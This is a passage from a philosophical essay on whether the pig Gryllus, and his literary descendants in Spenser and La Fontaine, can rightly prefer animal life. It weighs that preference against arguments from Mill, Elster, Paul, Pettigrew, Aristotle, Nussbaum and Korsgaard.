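His complaint still adds something that Plutarch's dialogue could not, because Gryllus was a pig and Odysseus could blame the drug for his opinions. Grill has his human form back and still prefers the hog's life, so the enchantment alone no longer explains the preference, though it may be part of the explanation. The staff may have repaired only his body, and life as a hog may have left him with habits that outlast the spell, like those of Machiavelli's runner. Spenser also shows only the first few minutes, and Grill might have felt differently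 after a month as a man. But anyone who wants to dismiss his preference now has to find something wrong with him as a man.

Guyon and the Palmer find different faults in Grill. Guyon says that Grill has forgotten the excellence of his creation and now chooses "to be a beast, and lack intelligence". A man who has forgotten something might remember it if reminded. The Palmer thinks that Grill belongs to the "dunghill kind", which delights in filth. He says, "Let Grill be Grill, and have his hoggish mind," and suggests that they leave while the wind is good.

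The Palmer is giving up on Grill here rather than respecting his choice, though his words sound tolerant out of context. He has already overruled Grill by restoring him to human form, and he now leaves him with a body he doesn't want, without offering to change him back or trying to persuade him. If the preference is Grill's own business, the Palmer should have asked before he used the staff, and if it is a sickness, he is abandoning a patient.

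The men who feel ashamed give the Palmer a better defence. As animals they attacked the men who had captured their mistress, so they would probably have refused to be restored, yet some of them now seem to regret the life they led. If the Palmer had asked first, these men might have stayed animals for good. That is a serious argument for restoring someone and asking afterwards, but only if the rescuer takes the later answer seriously, and Grill clearly objected to being restored.

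### La Fontaine's slaves to themselves

Jean de La Fontaine brought back the question of consent in "The Companions of Ulysses", which opens the twelfth book of his *Fables* (1694). He addressed the fable to Louis XIV's young grandson, the Duke of Burgundy. The animals are Ulysses's own crew. Circe's drink takes away their reason and, moments later, changes their bodies. She has fallen in love with Ulysses and agrees to restore the men, but she wonders whether they will accept and sends him to ask. He tells them that there is a remedy and that they can already speak again.

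Three animals answer at length, and each ends by saying that he does not want to change his condition. The lion has claws, teeth and a kingdom, and would be a common soldier again if he became human. When Ulysses tells the bear how ugly he has become, the bear replies that he looks as a bear should. He asks who told Ulysses that one shape is more beautiful than another, and lets the she-bear he loves judge his looks. Ulysses reproaches the wolf for eating a shepherdess's sheep, and the wolf replies that people would have eaten them anyway. He says that men strangle one another over a word, so if he must be a villain, he would rather be a wolf than a man.

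The bear's reply addresses the central issue in the dispute. Ulysses is judging a bear by human taste, and he has no neutral standpoint from which to show that human taste is the right standard. The she-bear isn't neutral either, but the bear needs her only to show that Ulysses's opinion is one among others.

Ulysses has no answer to any of them, so La Fontaine replies in his own voice. He says that the animals all gave up the praise that fine actions earn. They thought they were freeing themselves by following their passions, but they were slaves to themselves. He tells the young duke that the world is full of people like them, who deserve the duke's censure and hatred.

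This harsh verdict doesn't obviously fit the bear. People usually call a man a slave to himself when his appetites overrule his better judgement, and the bear reports no such struggle. La Fontaine could say that the bear has no better judgement left, because the drink destroyed his reason and Ulysses mentions only the return of speech. But then the drink is to blame, and the charge would hardly apply to the duke's contemporaries, who never drank it. La Fontaine, writing for a prince, also faults the animals for not caring about praise. Plutarch's Circe would have rejected that complaint, since she thought Odysseus a fool for chasing fame.

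La Fontaine despises the animals' choice but leaves them as they are. Spenser's Palmer despises Grill about as much and restores him anyway, so an author's contempt for a preference doesn't determine whether he lets someone override it. Gelli is gentler than either. He finally sides with the elephant, but he lets the ten other animals win their arguments and return to their lives without scolding them. Machiavelli passes no judgement, and his pig has the last word, perhaps only because Machiavelli stopped writing there.

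### How much they owe to Plutarch

Gelli acknowledges his debt to Plutarch in his dedication to Cosimo de' Medici, duke of Florence. He does not mention Machiavelli, from whom he probably took the idea of rewriting the dialogue. Casanova, in *Traduzioni e riusi del Grillo di Plutarco nel Rinascimento fiorentino*, suspects that Gelli avoided naming a well-known opponent of the Medici in a dedication to one of them.

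Machiavelli names no source, but the structure of his pig's speech shows that he used Plutarch. It covers three of the four traditional virtues and omits justice, just as the surviving Greek text does. Casanova thinks Machiavelli had read the dialogue in one of its fifteenth-century Latin translations and was working from memory. He warns against exaggerating Plutarch's influence, since the poem as a whole is a cross between Dante and Apuleius's Roman novel *The Golden Ass*, and many details come from the encyclopedist Pliny. But he is too cautious when he contrasts Machiavelli's animals, who die to escape their chains, with Plutarch's, who die fighting, because Gryllus also says that captured animals starve themselves to death.

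Judging by his name, Spenser's Grill must descend from Plutarch's Gryllus, since Homer names none of the pigs and Gelli's book, available in English since 1557, has no pig. But Spenser could have learned both the name and the refusal without reading the *Moralia*, because Erasmus had already joked in *The Praise of Folly* (1511) that Gryllus was wiser than Ulysses for preferring to grunt in his sty.

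Casanova also counts La Fontaine's fable among the works that Plutarch's dialogue inspired. Circe's doubt about whether the men will agree to become human again supports this, since it isn't in Homer, but La Fontaine could have found the same doubt in Gelli. Jacques Amyot's French translation of Plutarch's dialogue had been available since 1572, and a new French version of Gelli came out in 1681. The series of animals refusing one after another looks more like Gelli, whose *La Circe* also includes La Fontaine's lion, elephant and mole. The fable is good evidence that Plutarch's idea had lasted, but it can't show that La Fontaine took it directly from Plutarch.

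## Whether a changed mind's preference should count, from Mill to the present

La Fontaine could end the dispute by telling a young duke what to think of the animals, but a philosopher needs a reason for discounting the pig's preference that might persuade even someone who sides with the pig. The main modern attempts to find one come from philosophers who discuss the same question but were not writing about Plutarch. One of them, the nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill, even uses a pig as an example.

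### Mill's competent judges

Mill was defending utilitarianism, the theory that actions are right in so far as they promote happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Critics called this a doctrine "worthy only of swine". Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. To find out which of two is better, he says, we should consult competent judges, people who have known both and can appreciate both. He gives a weaker and a stronger condition:

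- A pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all competent judges prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to.
- It is higher in quality if they would keep it even at the cost of more discontent, and would not trade it for any amount of the other that their nature could enjoy.

Mill thinks competent judges clearly favour a life that uses the higher faculties, such as intellect and imagination. He says few people would agree to become an animal in return for all its pleasures, and those who imagine they would are so unhappy that they would change places with almost anyone. He attributes this reluctance to a sense of dignity, and concludes that "it is better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied". In his view, if the pig disagrees, it does so because it knows only its own side of the question, while the human being knows both.

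Mill's claim that a pig knows only its own side of the question is fair for an ordinary pig. But Gryllus says he has tried both lives, while Odysseus knows only the human one. Mill could answer that men eat, sleep and have sex, so they know an animal's pleasures well enough, but they know these pleasures as parts of a human life. A man who lies down in deep mud, for example, feels it through human skin and worries about his clothes.

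Mill's critics disagree about whether he is ranking single pleasures or whole lives. Hauskeller (2011), in *No Philosophy for Swine*, observes that people who love Mozart do not always choose the opera over sex, as they would if they never traded a higher pleasure for a lower one. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, suggests that Mill's ranking may apply to modes of existence. Someone who chooses dessert over a book this evening isn't choosing a life without reading. On this interpretation, Mill's test suits Circe's offer, which is a choice between living as a pig and living as a human.

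Hauskeller had already considered a version of this reply. He would refuse a life of endless bodily pleasure without books, but also one of endless books without bodily pleasure. His unwillingness to be a happy oyster therefore shows only that he needs both kinds of pleasure, not that one is superior. That need explains why Odysseus would be miserable in a sty, but it gives him no reason to think Gryllus is mistaken, because Gryllus no longer shares it.

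### Disqualifying the witness

Mill knew that many people who love noble things in their youth later sink into indolence, and he had to explain why their choice doesn't count against his view. The capacity for nobler feelings, he says, is "a very tender plant", which soon dies in most young people if their work and company don't exercise it. They then turn to lower pleasures because they can no longer enjoy any others. He doubts that anyone who remained equally susceptible to both kinds ever calmly preferred the lower.

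Mill thought the capacity for higher pleasures dies without use, so he could say that Gryllus, living in a sty, can no longer enjoy the human pleasures he is turning down. But Gryllus defines his terms, cites the poets and seems to enjoy the argument. If he can argue capably with Odysseus, he has at least some of the capacity that Mill would say he has lost. Circe may have given it to him only for the conversation, but he still refuses to become human while he has it.

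Mill would do better to point to Gryllus's life as a man. Someone who envied Odysseus's cloak more than his mind may never have had the higher pleasures. That would be a reason, independent of his present preference, to doubt what Gryllus says about human life. It also fits Gelli's version, where the only animal who agrees to become human again had been a philosopher.

The test is worthless without independent evidence of this kind. Hauskeller calls Mill's procedure "blatantly circular". We are supposed to learn which pleasures are higher by asking competent judges, but the only sign of competence Hauskeller can find in Mill is a preference for the higher pleasures. Mill could then dismiss any judge who preferred the lower pleasures, no matter how well that judge knew both lives.

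Hauskeller is right about the danger, but one could repair the test by checking capacity separately. We can find out whether someone can follow a poem or a proof without asking whether he would rather live as a pig. Enjoyment is harder to check, because a reader who understands a poem perfectly but finds it dull may have lost a capacity, or the poem may be dull. A repaired test would also have to apply to Odysseus. If losing the taste for human life makes Gryllus unfit to judge, then Odysseus is also unfit, because he never acquired a taste for the pig's life, and nobody is left to decide between the two lives.

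Mill says that when competent judges differ, the majority's verdict is final. Hauskeller asks how they could differ once Mill has excluded the unreliable ones, and why, if they can, the dissenters should not be the majority. In Gelli's dialogues they are the majority, since ten of the eleven animals who have lived both lives refuse to become human again. Mill would surely object that the former fisherman and farmer among them lacked cultivation, but then the verdict depends on who counts as a competent judge.

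Hauskeller also mentions the myth at the end of Plato's *Republic*, in which the dead choose their next lives. The musician Orpheus chooses to be a swan, and the warriors Ajax and Agamemnon choose to be a lion and an eagle. Nobody could say that Orpheus lacked cultivation. But in Plato's telling he chooses out of hatred for women, who had killed him, and Agamemnon chooses out of hatred for the human race, which had made him suffer. Mill had already allowed for people whose misery makes almost any other life attractive, so these cases trouble him less than Gryllus, who speaks from contentment. (The soul of Odysseus, in the same story, has lost its ambition and picks the quiet life of a private citizen.)

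### Whether remembering a life is enough

Gryllus no longer lives as a man, so he now knows human life from memory. Mill requires his judges to have "habits of self-consciousness and self-observation" as well as varied experience. An adult may remember loving a toy but be unable to recover any of the delight, and could easily conclude that the toy was never much fun. Gryllus may be in the same position when he looks back on Crete.

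Gryllus's memory of being human is better evidence for some claims than for others. He can report reliably that his craving for gold made him unhappy, because he doesn't need to feel it again to know that. His memory is a poorer guide to how good human life felt at its best. If Konstan is right that a pig who can reason is no longer simply a pig, his memory of life as a pig may be no better, since he may be remembering that life from the outside too. Spenser's Grill, who still longs to be a hog after being restored to human form, is certainly remembering it from the outside.

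Mill's own psychology makes it harder to single out the pig's preference as one that something caused. Millgram (2008), in *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes*, explains that Mill was an associationist, who thought that pleasure and pain spread from one idea to others connected with it. For example, someone who had a happy childhood in a neighbourhood goes on liking the place. On this theory, Gryllus may dislike human life because he associates it with envy, and Odysseus may love it because he associates it with home and fame.

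Millgram also points to a rule in Mill's *System of Logic* that we should not rely on an observed regularity beyond the conditions in which we observed it unless we can explain its causes. Everyone Mill could consult about animal life had always been human. Without a psychological explanation of why they preferred human life, he could not infer from their agreement what someone in Gryllus's position ought to prefer.

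### Sour grapes

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gives a different reason to discount a preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person comes to want less, without deciding to, because less is available. He contrasts this with deliberate character planning, as when a Stoic trains himself to want only what he can have. Adaptive preferences are awkward for utilitarians, because measuring welfare by satisfied wants means counting people as well off once they have given up hoping for anything better.

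Elster argues that if someone wants a thing, and is free either to have it or to do without it, necessity has not shaped the want. Gryllus's wish to remain a pig meets this condition. Although the pigs are shut in a sty, Odysseus has a ship ready, and Circe will restore anyone who agrees. Gryllus's refusal is therefore not a case of sour grapes, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have.

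The diagnosis could still be right. Gryllus presumably became content before Odysseus arrived, when he had no way out, and a preference formed under constraint can outlast it through habit or pride. Leaving the offer open for a year would test this better than a single conversation, but Odysseus is about to sail. Elster's account also leaves out Odysseus's main worry, that a drug could make a man love the sty directly, whether or not he had alternatives.

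Even if Gryllus's preference began in some disreputable way, overriding it might not help him. Becoming a contented pig could have been bad for the man, yet staying one could be good for the pig, because he now has a pig's wants. When Odysseus speaks of rescue, he conflates whether Circe wronged Gryllus with whether restoration would benefit him.

The online forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses the philosopher Richard Arneson's example of a pill that would replace his attachments with new ones and make him more satisfied over his lifetime. He already loves Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and would be very happy without the pill. He could sensibly refuse it because he cares about Sam and not only about being satisfied. Circe gave Gryllus something like this pill without asking him. Odysseus is now offering him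 another, since becoming human again might replace everything he cares about as a pig with the concerns of a man. If loyalty to his present attachments is a good reason for Arneson to refuse, Gryllus can give the same reason.

### Choices that change the chooser

The American philosopher L. A. Paul examines decisions of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as tasting an unfamiliar fruit, teach people what something is like when they could not have learned it any other way. Some change what a person cares about most. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both, and her examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

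She argues that people cannot make such choices rationally in the usual way, which is to imagine each outcome, judge how good it would be for them, and take into account how likely it is. You don't know what being a vampire is like, and your values will be different once you are one. Friends who have already become vampires may recommend it warmly, but perhaps they like it only because the bite has changed them.

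To Odysseus, Gryllus is one of these friends. The pig's enthusiasm is some evidence that pigs enjoy their lives, but Odysseus cannot tell from it whether he should want to become a creature with that enthusiasm. Gryllus has already been a man, so becoming one again might teach him little that is new, depending on how well he remembers, but it would still probably change what he wants. His ignorance is a weaker objection to his choice than Odysseus's would be to his own, but Gryllus too has to decide whether to judge the outcome by his present values or by those he would have afterwards.

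Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. This reason might appeal to Odysseus, who has himself tied to a mast so that he can hear the Sirens, but it is less useful to Gryllus, who has already made that discovery.

### Averaging the man and the pig

Richard Pettigrew, a British philosopher, thinks people can choose rationally even when their values change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) he treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like the members of a group. Each self gives every option a value, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average.

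Here is an invented example. The man whom Circe drugged rates human life 10 and pig life 2. The pig he became rates human life 3 and pig life 9. Let *w* be the weight on the man's ratings, between 0 and 1, so that the pig's ratings get the remaining 1 − *w*. The averages are:

- Human life: 10*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 7*w*
- Pig life: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

Pig life wins when 9 − 7*w* is greater than 3 + 7*w*, which means when *w* is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

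| Weight on the man (*w*) | Human life | Pig life |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 3/7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

With equal weights, the man's preference prevails because he rates the two lives 8 points apart and the pig rates them only 6 apart. But this assumes that a point means the same to both of them. If we double the pig's ratings to 6 and 18, his preferences don't change, since he still rates pig life three times as high as human life. Yet with equal weights, human life now averages 8 and pig life 10, so the pig's preference prevails. We would need something to put their ratings on a common scale, perhaps an experience that matters equally to both, such as the pain of a burn. But a change as great as Circe's might leave no such experience, and we would have to know how much the burn mattered to each of them before we could use it.

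It is just as hard to decide how much weight the former man's wishes should have. One could give them none, because he is gone and no longer has any wishes to satisfy. But people often think they should honour the wishes of the dead, and the wishes of a man who dreaded becoming a pig deserve some weight too. The man who would exist after restoration is a third self to consider. He would probably be glad to be human again, although Spenser's Grill was not, but he will never exist if Gryllus refuses. Counting his gratitude in advance would favour restoration, but the future pig who would enjoy another year in the mud will exist only if Gryllus does refuse.

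Pettigrew's method helps by making the disagreement more precise, but it does not determine what the weight *w* should be. Odysseus and Gryllus will each be inclined to choose a weight that favours the life he already values, and they would need an outside standpoint to show that one weight was fair to both.

### Judging from inside a life

Aristotle offers Odysseus a way to refuse a pig's life without claiming such a standpoint. In *Nicomachean Ethics* 9.4, while discussing how a good person relates to himself, he says that no one would choose to have every good thing if it meant becoming someone else. God already possesses the good, he says, but that does nothing for anyone else, and each of us wants good things for himself as whatever he is. Aristotle adds that the thinking part of a person seems to be what each of us is, or is most of all.

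If becoming a pig would destroy that part, Odysseus can grant that pigs are happy and still see no benefit to himself in becoming one. But Gryllus can use the same remark. If Circe's drug turned the man into someone else, then restoration would replace the pig with someone else, and Gryllus can refuse it for Aristotle's reason. If he has been the same individual throughout, as he assumes when he talks about his time in Crete, the remark gives neither of them a reason to refuse. Odysseus cannot consistently hold that a self is lost when a man becomes a pig but not when the pig becomes a man again.

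In *Aristotle on Human Nature and the Foundations of Ethics* (1995), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum asks how a fact about human nature can support a conclusion about how to live. Her example is Aristotle's claim that a self-sufficient life must include family, friends and fellow citizens, because human beings are by nature political. A hermit might deny that people are naturally political, or agree and ask why he should care.

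Nussbaum answers that Aristotle's account of human nature already involves value judgments, rather than deriving values from neutral biological facts. Kallhoff (2017), in *Realistischer Humanismus*, quotes the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who calls this conception "internal and evaluative". We decide what belongs to human nature partly by asking what a life could not lose and still count as a human life for one of us. We answer from within human life, using our deepest beliefs about what is worthwhile in it. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates argues similarly that a life of pleasure without memory or thought would be the life of a mollusc.

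Nussbaum also argues that nobody can consistently dispute the place of practical reason and sociability in human life, because anyone who disputes it is already reasoning with other people. This is awkward for Gryllus, who spends the whole dialogue trying to persuade Odysseus. But he can agree that reasoning and company are essential to a human life and still say that he doesn't want one. Using reason to defend his choice doesn't commit him to wanting a life organised around it. Nussbaum's argument also doesn't apply to a pig who keeps eating and never argues.

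Gryllus's strongest reply is to argue as Nussbaum does. If human beings may judge from within human life what is essential to it, a pig may judge from within a pig's life that mud and a full stomach are essential to his. If Odysseus objects that these are only a pig's values, Gryllus can give the answer that La Fontaine's bear gave about his own looks.

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives this reply some support. She argues in *Animal Selves and the Good* that nothing can be good or bad without being good or bad for some creature. She also argues, in her *Precis of Fellow Creatures* (2022), that it makes no sense to say that human beings are superior to the other animals or that their lives are better. If so, Odysseus has no grounds for looking down on the pigs. But Gryllus's main thesis, that animals live better than people, fails too, because on Korsgaard's view it makes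 no more sense than the opposite claim.

Her view is easiest to apply to creatures that remain the same kind of creature. Pigs and human beings each have a life that is good for their kind, and they don't normally have to choose between the two. Gryllus does, and we cannot tell him to pursue the good of the creature he is until we know whether that creature is the pig Circe made or the man she made it from.

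Korsgaard identifies a difference that might matter here. Human beings, she says, are aware of the considerations that move them to act, and can evaluate them and change their conduct accordingly. A person can do this without an outside standpoint, by using some of his values to criticise other values he holds. Gryllus condemns his old love of gold because it made him miserable, and Odysseus could ask whether fame is worth the dangers he means to face for it. An ordinary pig presumably cannot examine its fondness for mud. Odysseus could fairly say that Gryllus would be giving up a way of correcting his own mistakes, and that this should worry him even if he is happy now. Gryllus might reply that he needs this ability less as a pig because he makes fewer mistakes.
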